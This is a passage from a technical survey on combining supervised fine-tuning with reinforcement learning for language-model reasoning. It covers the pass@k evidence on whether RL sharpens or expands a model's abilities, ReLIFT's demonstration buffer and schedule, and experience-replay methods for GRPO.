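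Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made a better-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with SFT and once with the DAPO version of RL, and sampled 256 answers per question.

| Benchmark | Base pass@256 | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
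| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

SFT never scored below the base model, while RL did on four of the six benchmarks. RL gained on the two AIME sets, but each has 30 questions, so the gains amount to one question on one set and two on the other. With a single answer per question, RL scored higher than SFT on Minerva, 40.8 to 36.0.

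The size of the loss varies. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six different RL algorithms, pass@1 on their held-out test rose from 10.2 to between 23.8 and 28.1. Pass@256 went from 69.1 to between 67.0 and 69.7, with three of the six algorithms matching or slightly beating the base model. The loss became clear only with longer training. After 150, 300 and 450 steps of GRPO, pass@256 was 68.3, 66.6 and 63.9, while pass@1 kept rising. These runs are good evidence that RL added little at 256 samples, but weaker evidence that RL necessarily reduces a model's coverage.

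Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked out 29 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each from the original model, which solved all 29 at least once. These problems weren't very hard for the original model. Its average pass rate on them was 23.5%, high enough for RL to get groups of samples that mix right and wrong answers. The experiment shows how ordinary gains from RL come about, but it isn't evidence about questions the model always fails.

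Part of such a gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. In another small model, Du and colleagues found that a short RL run raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. So RL taught the format first and improved the reasoning more slowly.

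### Why RL might stay close to the base model

There is also a theoretical argument for sharpening. *On the Limits of RLVR*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports a proof that RL mostly preserves the base model's support, the set of answers to which it gives a positive probability. Taken literally, this restricts very little, because that set includes every possible text. Wu and colleagues therefore use a practical version, in which a question is within a model's reach if the model's pass rate on it is above some small threshold. They test this by checking whether a fixed number of samples includes a correct answer.

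They also work out what an idealised form of RL would do to one question. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model's pass rate is $p$, the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

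Every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor. The new pass rate is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 99, a pass rate of 1% rises to 50%. A pass rate of one in a million rises to about one in ten thousand, which is a larger proportional gain but still leaves the question out of reach in practice. The base model limits RL in this sense, because RL amplifies the base model's existing chance of success, which is close to zero on the hardest questions.

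In the same formula, $p^*$ is never below $p$, so idealised RL never makes the model worse at any question. The theory therefore explains why RL struggles to teach a model to solve new questions, but not why real RL makes it fail questions it used to solve. Those losses must come from things the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of rollouts and the use of one set of parameters for all questions.

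Two papers from 2026 look for the cause there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to questions at the edge of the base model's ability, where the correct approach is rare. In its simplified model of a question with two approaches, training can settle on the wrong one before ever sampling the right one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points to continued training on questions that have already produced a correct rollout. More RL on such a question adds almost nothing to pass@k at large $k$ (at a pass rate of 2%, pass@256 is already 99.4%), but it does harm by reducing the variety of the answers.

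Reduced variety explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the RL model and the base model. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, until the RL model's entropy matched the base model's. This improved the RL model's pass@k slightly, but not to the base model's level.

### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that RL could find strategies the base model would not produce even under extensive sampling, if training went on for long enough. They started with a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained it with a version of GRPO that replaces the frozen reference copy from time to time so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

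Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the model with far more samples per question, 8,192 in mathematics and 2,048 on most other tasks. Out of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. The base model alone solved 163, and ProRL alone solved 36. A later version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175 relative to the base model. Two copies of the same model would also differ on some questions by chance, but the gains and losses would be about equal, so these imbalances are real. For some other models, the imbalance is small enough to be noise. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

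The picture is more varied on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that formed part of ProRL's training data.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Most samples | Base, most samples | ProRL, most samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring (20 vertices) | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
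| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On Boxnet, ProRL kept a clear lead over the base model even at 16,384 samples, which is hard to explain by sharpening alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could often do the separate steps of such puzzles but rarely got them all right in one answer, and that RL taught it to combine them reliably. Formatting might also contribute to the lead. The base model often gave answers in a form the checker rejected, so the researchers clarified the instructions and cleaned up its output with rules before scoring. A stricter test, such as the one behind ProRL's original scores, would have made RL's effect look larger.

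More training steps don't help indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall, so the company tried more rollouts per question instead. Wu and colleagues saw a similar reversal on a smaller scale when they trained a DeepSeek 1.5B model with DAPO for 300 steps. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0 to 73.3, then fell to 66.7 by the end. On OlympiadBench, it fell from 88.0 to 79.7.

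### From zero to a hundred percent

The clearest case of expansion comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted a task that could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the machines and wrote their own puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the machine has to accept every tape that contains a certain pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family before RL, with 128 attempts at each, and solved all of them afterwards.

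Ordinary GRPO had failed on the same puzzles because it rewarded only programs that passed every test case, and none did. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. If none of the sixteen rollouts passes every test, but some pass three out of ten and others pass six, their advantages differ, and GRPO can reinforce the better attempts.

Training with this reward alone did not teach the model to solve the puzzles. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. The partial reward gives credit to programs that pass many tests, even if they lack the idea that solves the puzzle. But the warm-up raised the chance of a complete solution from practically zero to a level where RL could occasionally find one. The researchers then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved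 fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers call this grokking, the machine-learning term for abrupt learning after a long plateau.

Very few successes seem to be enough to start this process. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each. If one program in ten thousand is correct, a mixed group appears only about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times over 450 steps.

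The experiment refutes the claim that RL can never take a model from consistent failure to success, and it did so without using demonstrations. But it needed a reward that scored slightly better attempts above bad ones. Test cases easily provide such a reward for programs, but a mathematics problem with a single final answer does not. In another set of tasks, which involve simulating bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

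### Building on known skills

A model's pre-training data is usually too large and too poorly documented for anyone to know what the model has already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own small models (100 million parameters) only on synthetic arithmetic stories. They defined a story's difficulty as the number of operations needed to solve it, and pre-trained the models on stories with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was also correct.

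On stories with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it trained on. RL on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts, did raise pass@128, both on that range and on stories with 15 to 20 operations, where the original model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. These gains disappeared when the training stories were too easy or too hard.

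The researchers conclude that RL expands a model's abilities when pre-training has left room for improvement and the RL questions are just beyond what the model can do reliably. This would explain much of the disagreement. The pre-training of modern models covers standard mathematics and programming questions well, so Yue and colleagues tested RL where it could add the least.

The model still needed to have met the basic steps in a new setting before RL could teach it to chain them together there. In a second experiment, the model learned long problems in one kind of story during pre-training, but any problems it saw in another kind had only two operations. When the second kind made up none of the pre-training data, or 0.1% of it, RL on both kinds failed to transfer the skill to the second. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by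 Yuan and co-workers in which RL taught a model to apply functions in combinations it had never seen.

*Select and Improve* examines where such gains come from, using an invented arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result, which is easy to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps, using forward solutions for one, backward solutions for another, and a random mixture of both for the third. All three scored about 80%. The researchers then applied RL on problems with six to nine steps.

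The copy whose SFT data had only forward solutions levelled off at around 60%, and the one with only backward solutions at around 50%. The copy with both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. RL also made the model more accurate at carrying out each method, as long as the RL problems were harder than the SFT ones. In these experiments, RL never produced a method missing from the demonstrations.

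The variety of the demonstrations set the limit on what RL could achieve, which is encouraging for combining SFT with RL. It also suggests that a few demonstrations of an unfamiliar method could help more than many of a familiar one. A supervised stage helped similarly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They used part of a fixed computing budget for ordinary next-token training on stories of 11 to 14 operations and the rest for RL on the same range. This beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest stories. Performance on those stories improved most when RL got the larger share of the budget, while a small amount of RL gave the best pass@1 on the 11-to-14 range. The supervised stage came first in all these runs, so they don't show whether alternating between the two would do better.

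### RL on a half-trained model

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether the effect of RL depends on the order of training. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy separately with RL alone, SFT on one solution per problem, and that SFT followed by RL, all using the same grade-school problems. They repeated the SFT runs with all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, and tested the results on GSM8K with up to 32 samples per question.

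RL worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions.

The effect of RL on pass@32 depended on whether SFT came first. When RL was applied directly to a pre-trained copy, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which is expansion. When it was applied after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which is sharpening. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine what the model knew. On their reading, the sharpening that others reported results from the SFT stage that usually precedes RL.

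That conclusion goes further than the results. The runs with RL alone, SFT alone (with one solution per problem) and SFT followed by RL all ended with similar pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 before RL began, leaving RL less to gain. The labels "expansion" and "sharpening" therefore partly reflect pass@32 at the start of RL, rather than at the end. The explanation also doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' mathematics models, which showed sharpening without a separate SFT stage. Those models had far more pre-training, and Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen models in particular seem to have had a late stage of training on data that resembles RL tasks. "Base model" may therefore mean something quite different in the two studies.

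The expansion was also less dependable on other tests. On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone did worse than SFT followed by RL at every pre-training checkpoint. A larger model, with four billion parameters, showed the same gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pre-training narrowed its gap. On GSM8K, SFT with all 23 solutions beat RL alone at 8 and 32 samples, so RL did not find as many ways to solve the problems as varied demonstrations could supply. Some runs on copies pre-trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed completely, depending on the random seed, and the reported figures come only from the runs that worked.

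Bansal and colleagues also tested the trained models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Both kinds of SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL alone left it almost unchanged. This agrees with Shenfeld's results on forgetting and extends them to much earlier stages of pre-training. But the SFT and RL runs differed in more than their loss functions. The listed learning rate for SFT was forty times that for RL, and the RL runs included a small KL penalty. SFT might have lowered the score less with a lower learning rate. In another experiment, averaging SFT and RL updates at every step also avoided the drop.

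### What pass@k measures

Nearly all of this evidence rests on pass@k, which has some problems at large $k$. The most obvious is that a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With 1,024 guesses, the chance that at least one is correct is 64%, and with 8,192 it is over 99.9%. Models don't guess at random, but a model that gives many different answers has more chances to be right by accident. This favours base models, because reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL reduced the entropy of the final answers from 1.30 to 0.66 across five mathematics benchmarks.

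Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest questions each model had solved, those with a pass rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On a version of AIME 2024 without the easily guessed questions, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the RL model. So most of the base models' rare successes were genuine, although these samples are small. The programming results are also hard to explain mainly by luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

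Changing $k$ can reverse the conclusion. On the family-relationships puzzles, ProRL led the base model by 86% to 78% at 32 samples, tied with it at 64 and trailed by 86% to 90% at 128. Stopping at 32 samples, as Bansal and colleagues did, would have made this look like expansion. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 brings a loss in pass@k, and for Bansal's models that loss could appear beyond 32 samples. More samples can also reveal a gain. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends the measure to models that act over several rounds. In its tests, expansion showed up at 64 samples because it affected only a small set of problems.

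A model can have the same average pass@k on a programming or language benchmark before and after RL even though it has gained some questions and lost others. Wu and colleagues found that a 7B model solved 12 of 50 language questions before RL and 12 after, but only ten were the same. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed individual problems through training and found that a fair number of initially unsolved ones became solvable, while a growing number could no longer be solved. A falling average is therefore weak evidence that RL taught the model nothing new.

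Wu and colleagues also calculate how high a pass rate could still be, at 95% confidence, after $n$ failures in a row:

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A model that fails all 8 attempts at a problem could still have a pass rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.04% after 8,192. The Manufactoria result is stronger evidence than 128 failures on a single puzzle would be, because the model failed on a whole family of similar puzzles. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average pass rate was probably below one in 4,000.

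Even a correct pass@k curve doesn't settle what should count as an ability. The base model solved every dice puzzle within 8,192 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' definition RL taught it nothing there. Within eight attempts, however, the base model solved only 2% of the puzzles, while ProRL solved 92%. That difference might not matter to someone who can check answers automatically and run thousands of attempts, but for everyone else the base model couldn't do the task.

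### When each result holds

The results are easier to reconcile once the starting point and the number of samples are set side by side.

| Source | Starting model and task | Largest $k$ | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Extensively pre-trained models, standard benchmarks | 1,024 | Sharpening, with losses at large $k$ |
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, a distilled model after long RL | 16,384 | Mostly sharpening; expansion on a few puzzles |
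| Sun and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model, unfamiliar puzzles, partial credit first | 128 | Expansion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small model, problems like those in pre-training | 128 | Sharpening |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same model, RL on slightly harder problems | 128 | Expansion on harder problems |
| Bansal and colleagues | Partly pre-trained model, grade-school problems | 32 | Expansion |
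| Bansal and colleagues | Same model after SFT on the same problems | 32 | Sharpening |

Expansion tends to occur when the task is new to the model but made up of steps it already knows, and when the reward or the choice of questions gives it some early successes. Sharpening is the likely result on familiar tasks, which include most of the mathematics benchmarks used to test interleaving.

For someone designing an interleaved run, whether RL will solve a question within the training budget matters more than whether it could ever solve it. If a run visits each question ten times with eight rollouts per visit, a question with a 5% pass rate has a 98% chance of producing at least one success, while a question with a 0.1% pass rate has only an 8% chance. A demonstration could save a great deal of sampling on the harder question but is probably unnecessary for the easier one.

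## How does an interleaved training run work, and what does each buffer hold?

ReLIFT uses the eight rollouts that GRPO already samples to identify which questions need a demonstration, so this step requires no extra computation. It repeats the step throughout the run as the model improves.

### One turn of the loop

Each RL step starts with 128 questions. The model writes eight answers to each, a program gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the trainer uses these 1,024 rollouts for a GRPO update. Ma and colleagues use a simplified GRPO without the KL penalty, the division by answer length or the division by the standard deviation. Without that last division, the only correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. The paper's appendix lists an update batch of 64. If that number counts questions, as the 128 does, each set of rollouts supplies two updates.

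For each question on which all eight rollouts failed, ReLIFT obtains a demonstration, discards it if its final answer is wrong, and otherwise adds it to a buffer:

$$\mathcal{B}\leftarrow\mathcal{B}\cup\{(x,y^*):\ \text{acc}(x)=0,\ \text{answer}(y^*)=a_x\}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the buffer, $x$ the question, $y^*$ the demonstration, $\text{acc}(x)$ the share of the eight rollouts that were correct, and $a_x$ the known answer. Once the buffer holds $M$ pairs (64 in the recommended configuration), the trainer draws $M$ of them and takes one SFT step, which minimises

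$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})-\frac{\alpha}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}H_t$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the second, $H_t$ is the model's entropy at position $t$ of the demonstration, so the loss is lower if the model spreads probability over several next tokens while it learns the text. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

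```
buffer = empty
repeat for each RL step:
    take the next 128 questions
    for each question:
        sample 8 answers from the current model
        give each answer a reward of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong)
    update the model with GRPO on all the answers
    for each question with no correct answer:
        get a demonstration
        if its final answer is correct:
            add the question and demonstration to the buffer
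    if the buffer holds at least 64 pairs:
        draw 64 pairs and remove them
        take one SFT step on them, with the entropy term
```

The pairs must leave the buffer after use, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. If they stayed, the buffer would remain full, and an SFT step would follow every RL step.

### A schedule that adapts

The ratio of SFT steps to RL steps depends on the share $u$ of questions that go unsolved, rather than being set in advance. Each RL step adds about $128u$ pairs, so a buffer of 64 fills in about $64/(128u)=1/(2u)$ steps. The table gives illustrative cases, assuming that every unsolved question has a valid demonstration.

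| Unsolved share | Pairs added per RL step | RL steps per SFT step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 1 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 50 |

At 20%, the buffer holds about 51 pairs after two RL steps and 77 after three, so the first SFT step comes after the third. The roughly 13 leftover pairs shorten the next wait, so the average wait is 2.5 RL steps. At 5%, the buffer takes ten steps to fill. SFT therefore happens often at the start, when the model fails a lot, and less often as the model improves.

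The real run used 8,640 demonstrations over 600 RL steps. In batches of 64, that is 135 SFT steps, or one for every 4.4 RL steps. These figures imply that the model failed on about 11% of the questions it was given.

The rule works poorly when the questions are too hard. If the model fails half of them, an SFT step follows every RL step, and the experiments below suggest that such frequent SFT is harmful. The original training set was too difficult for Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, so Ma and colleagues replaced it with 11,000 questions that had shorter solutions.

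### Demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1

In ReLIFT's experiments, only the choice of questions happened online, although the method's full name includes the words "online fine-tuning". Ma and colleagues prepared the demonstrations before training. They started with 94,000 questions and R1's solutions to them, removed solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, and kept about 46,000. During training, demonstrations were simply looked up, and their final answers had already been checked. R1 had therefore solved every question in the run, so the experiments don't cover problems beyond the teacher's ability.

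The researchers acknowledge that, judged by these experiments alone, their approach is a form of distillation. They argue that the algorithm would work equally well with solutions from human experts, and that collecting solutions during training need not slow it down, because someone else can write them while the RL update runs. That seems realistic if another model writes them, but it would be hard for people to keep up. The run took about 52 hours on eight GPUs, so each RL step lasted around five minutes, and the buffer took in about 166 demonstrations an hour.

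### How often, and on which questions

To find out which parts of the design matter, Ma and colleagues trained three altered versions of ReLIFT. The first took an SFT step after every RL step, using demonstrations for the same batch of questions. The second took one after every eighth RL step. The third kept ReLIFT's timing but filled the buffer with random questions from outside the hardest group. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

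| Version | Average score | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.4 | 1,542 |
| RL alone | 46.9 | 2,175 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 3,502 |
| SFT after every eighth RL step | 49.1 | 3,716 |
| SFT on random easier questions | 45.5 | 5,268 |
| SFT after every RL step | 23.8 | 6,743 |

The version with constant SFT performed worse than the untrained model. Ma and colleagues suspect the two objectives conflicted. This version's answers also averaged close to the 8,192-token limit, so many probably hit the limit before reaching a result. SFT on easier questions did slightly worse than no SFT at all, which supports ReLIFT's choice of harder questions.

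The fixed-interval version's loss of 3.5 points may not come from the timing alone. According to the paper, this version used as many demonstrations as ReLIFT. Over 600 RL steps it would have had only 75 SFT steps, so each would have needed about 115 demonstrations instead of 64. The description also doesn't specify whether those demonstrations were for unsolved questions.

A second experiment varied the buffer size $M$ and the difficulty threshold, the highest pass rate at which a question still gets a demonstration. These runs lasted 400 steps, and the scores cover only the five mathematics benchmarks.

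| Question gets a demonstration if | $M=32$ | $M=64$ | $M=128$ | $M=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 rollouts are correct | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| At most 1 of 8 is correct | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| At most 2 of 8 are correct | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

Halving the buffer from 64 to 32 doesn't change which questions are selected, but it makes SFT steps twice as frequent, with half as many examples in each. In the top row this lowered the score by eight points, so frequent SFT steps seem to be harmful even on the right questions. The best scores lie along a diagonal for the same reason. A looser threshold fills the buffer faster, and a larger buffer offsets this by requiring more pairs before each SFT step.

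ReLIFT is therefore quite sensitive to these two settings. Seven of the twelve combinations scored below the 47.0 that RL alone reached on the same benchmarks, although RL alone trained for 600 steps.

The entropy coefficient seems to matter less. Of the values tested, 0.0001 gave the best average, 52.6, and setting it higher, lower or to zero lowered the average by at most two or three points. Any difference is surprising, because with a coefficient of 0.0001 the entropy term changes the loss by only 0.00014 even at a position with four equally likely tokens, while a demonstration token with a probability of one half adds 0.69. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

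### Why demonstrations and rollouts stay apart

ReLIFT keeps only a buffer of demonstrations and discards its rollouts after each update. Other methods also keep rollouts, which need different handling from demonstrations.

| | Demonstration | Stored rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A person or a stronger model | An earlier version of the same model |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | GRPO, with an advantage and a probability ratio |
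| Record needed | Question and solution | Also the advantage, the sampling step and each token's probability at that step |
| Effect of age | The text stays valid, but the model may no longer need it | The text drifts away from what the current model would write |
| Rule of entry | All eight rollouts failed, and the demonstration is correct | The group had both right and wrong answers |

The loss is the main obstacle to mixing demonstrations with rollouts. GRPO's probability ratio requires the probability the model gave each token when sampling it, which doesn't exist for a demonstration because the model never sampled it. The same group of rollouts also can't add to both buffers. If all eight attempts at a question fail, the question goes to the demonstration buffer and there are no rollouts worth storing, but if only some fail, the rollouts are stored and the question isn't added to the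 demonstration buffer.

Researchers working on games and robots faced the same problem earlier. Many of their methods train a network to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. Such a network can learn from anyone's actions, so old or borrowed experience is easier to reuse than in GRPO. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced one such method, DQfD, for Atari games. DQfD stored expert play and the program's own play in one buffer. When the buffer was full, it discarded the program's oldest experience but never the expert's, according to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). DQfD also gave expert moves a higher chance of being sampled and applied an additional supervised loss only to them, according to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018). That loss pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that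 of every alternative by a fixed margin.

DQfD needed its supervised loss as well as the stored demonstrations. The DQfD paper compared the method with three alternatives on two games. One filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start and another mixed demonstrations into every batch, but neither had a supervised loss. Both did much worse than DQfD and the third alternative, which used a cross-entropy loss.

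Nair, McGrew and colleagues worked on robot control in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) and kept demonstrations in a buffer of their own. *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning* (2021) adapts this design, drawing a fixed number of examples from each buffer at every update. Nair's imitation loss is

$$L_{BC}=\sum_{i=1}^{N_D}\big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\ \mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

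where $s_i$ is a situation from a demonstration, $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did, $\pi(s_i)$ is what the robot would do, and $Q$ is the estimated future reward. The last factor is 1 if the demonstrator's action has the higher estimate and 0 if not, so the robot imitates only where imitation should help. ReLIFT's rule has a similar purpose. GRPO has no network that estimates future reward, so ReLIFT relies on eight failures as evidence that the demonstrator does better.

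RLPD, the method in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), is simpler. It takes half of every batch from existing data and half from new experience, with no separate imitation loss. It outperformed earlier work by up to 2.5 times on a set of 30 tasks. The exact split made little difference, although using 25% existing data slightly improved the final result on one walking task and made learning slower and less reliable on tasks with rare rewards. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the fixed, random split because it does not account for which examples are useful at a given stage of training. ReLIFT avoids this problem because its share of demonstrations depends on what the model currently fails.

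### Replaying the model's own successes

Standard GRPO uses each rollout briefly and then discards it, even if it is the only correct answer in dozens of attempts at a hard question. Experience replay stores rollouts so the model can train on them again. It is routine in games and robotics, but the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes RL for language models as still overwhelmingly on-policy.

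Replay mainly saves compute on generation, which can take over 80% of the total according to *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a detailed walk-through of *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*. Suppose training on a batch takes one unit of compute and generating it takes $\mu$ units. Without replay, each update takes $1+\mu$ units. With replay, the trainer doesn't have to wait for new rollouts, and an update takes $1+W/T$ units, where $W$ processors generate and $T$ train. If six processors generate and two train, and neither group is ever idle, then $\mu$ is 3 and an update takes 4 units. Moving one processor from generation to training reduces this to 2.7. With this kind of change, the researchers matched the accuracy of ordinary training on mathematics problems while using up to 40% less compute for generation.

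The paper also derives how much reuse is best:

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

Here $y^*$ is the number of rollouts the trainer should process for each new one, $x$ is the number of steps a rollout stays in the buffer, and $\rho$ measures how similar the stored rollouts are to each other. With $x$ and $\rho$ fixed, if generation takes four times as much compute, the best amount of reuse doubles. More reuse also has drawbacks, because the model sees less variety and learns from older text.

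Stored rollouts can do harm as they age, in two ways. The current model may no longer write anything like the stored answer, and the stored advantage may be out of date. A rollout that was the only success in its group of eight has an advantage of +2.65. If the model later improves to seven successes in eight, a new correct answer would get only +0.38, but the stored one would still count seven times as much. Correcting the advantage would require generating a new group of rollouts, which storage was meant to avoid.

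Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, measured the effect of the age of stored rollouts. Their buffer stores individual rollouts and deletes each one after a set number of steps. Every batch keeps all the new rollouts from mixed groups and adds one old rollout for every two new ones, favouring old rollouts with large advantages. In a group of eight with one success, the success is about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as any one of the failures. The table shows results for a 1.7B model on five mathematics benchmarks, with one run for each setting.

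| Maximum age | Average accuracy | Average pass@k ($k$ = 8 or 16) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75 | 27.64 |
| 1 step | 16.49 | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 16.58 | 32.35 |
| 60 steps | 15.28 | 26.66 |

Replaying rollouts up to 60 steps old gave worse results than no replay. Replay also hurt when Yoo and colleagues drew the whole batch from a single pool of old and new rollouts. A 4B model's accuracy fell to 23.5, from 26.7 without replay. This is probably because the pool held ten steps' worth of old rollouts, so only about one in eleven rollouts in a batch would be new, compared with two thirds in the better design.

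The better design brings modest gains. Over three runs, it raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 27.8 to 29.4, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points. Pass@k rose more, from 42.0 to 48.9. A single run with an 8B model showed no improvement. The walk-through of the other replay paper also reports larger gains in pass@k than in pass@1, so replay may preserve some of the variety that RL usually removes. But *ReFlow (2026)* warns that replay alone doesn't guarantee better training overall.

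Other methods limit the harm from old buffer data. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) fills gaps in a batch with the most recently stored mixed groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores only questions of medium difficulty and has the current model answer them again, which keeps the data on-policy but requires as much generation as new questions would. *Buffer Matters* (2026) has the current model retry questions it used to find difficult, and trains on the ones it now sometimes solves. ReLIFT doesn't recheck its stored questions, so a question may stay in the buffer for ten steps and be used for SFT after the model has learned to solve it.

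Several methods store only correct answers. *ExGRPO* (2025) keeps the model's past correct answers to each question and retires questions once the model has solved them. Half of each batch comes from this store, but only after the model's accuracy passes 35%, according to *DyJR* (2026). When a question has several stored answers, ExGRPO picks the one with the lowest entropy. On average over five models, it beat on-policy RL by 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on general benchmarks. *RLEP* (2025) trains a model to the end, collects its correct answers, and then restarts training from the beginning with those answers mixed in.

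A stored success can also restore the training signal for a question that the model has stopped solving. *Learning to Adjudicate* (November 2026), a paper on judging product search results, keeps up to eight past successes per question and scores them together with the new rollouts. If eight new rollouts fail and one stored success joins them, the group again contains both successes and failures, and the success gets an advantage of +2.83. Replay can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations an interleaved run needs, but it can't replace demonstrations for questions the model has never solved, because those questions have no stored successes.

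### One buffer for everything

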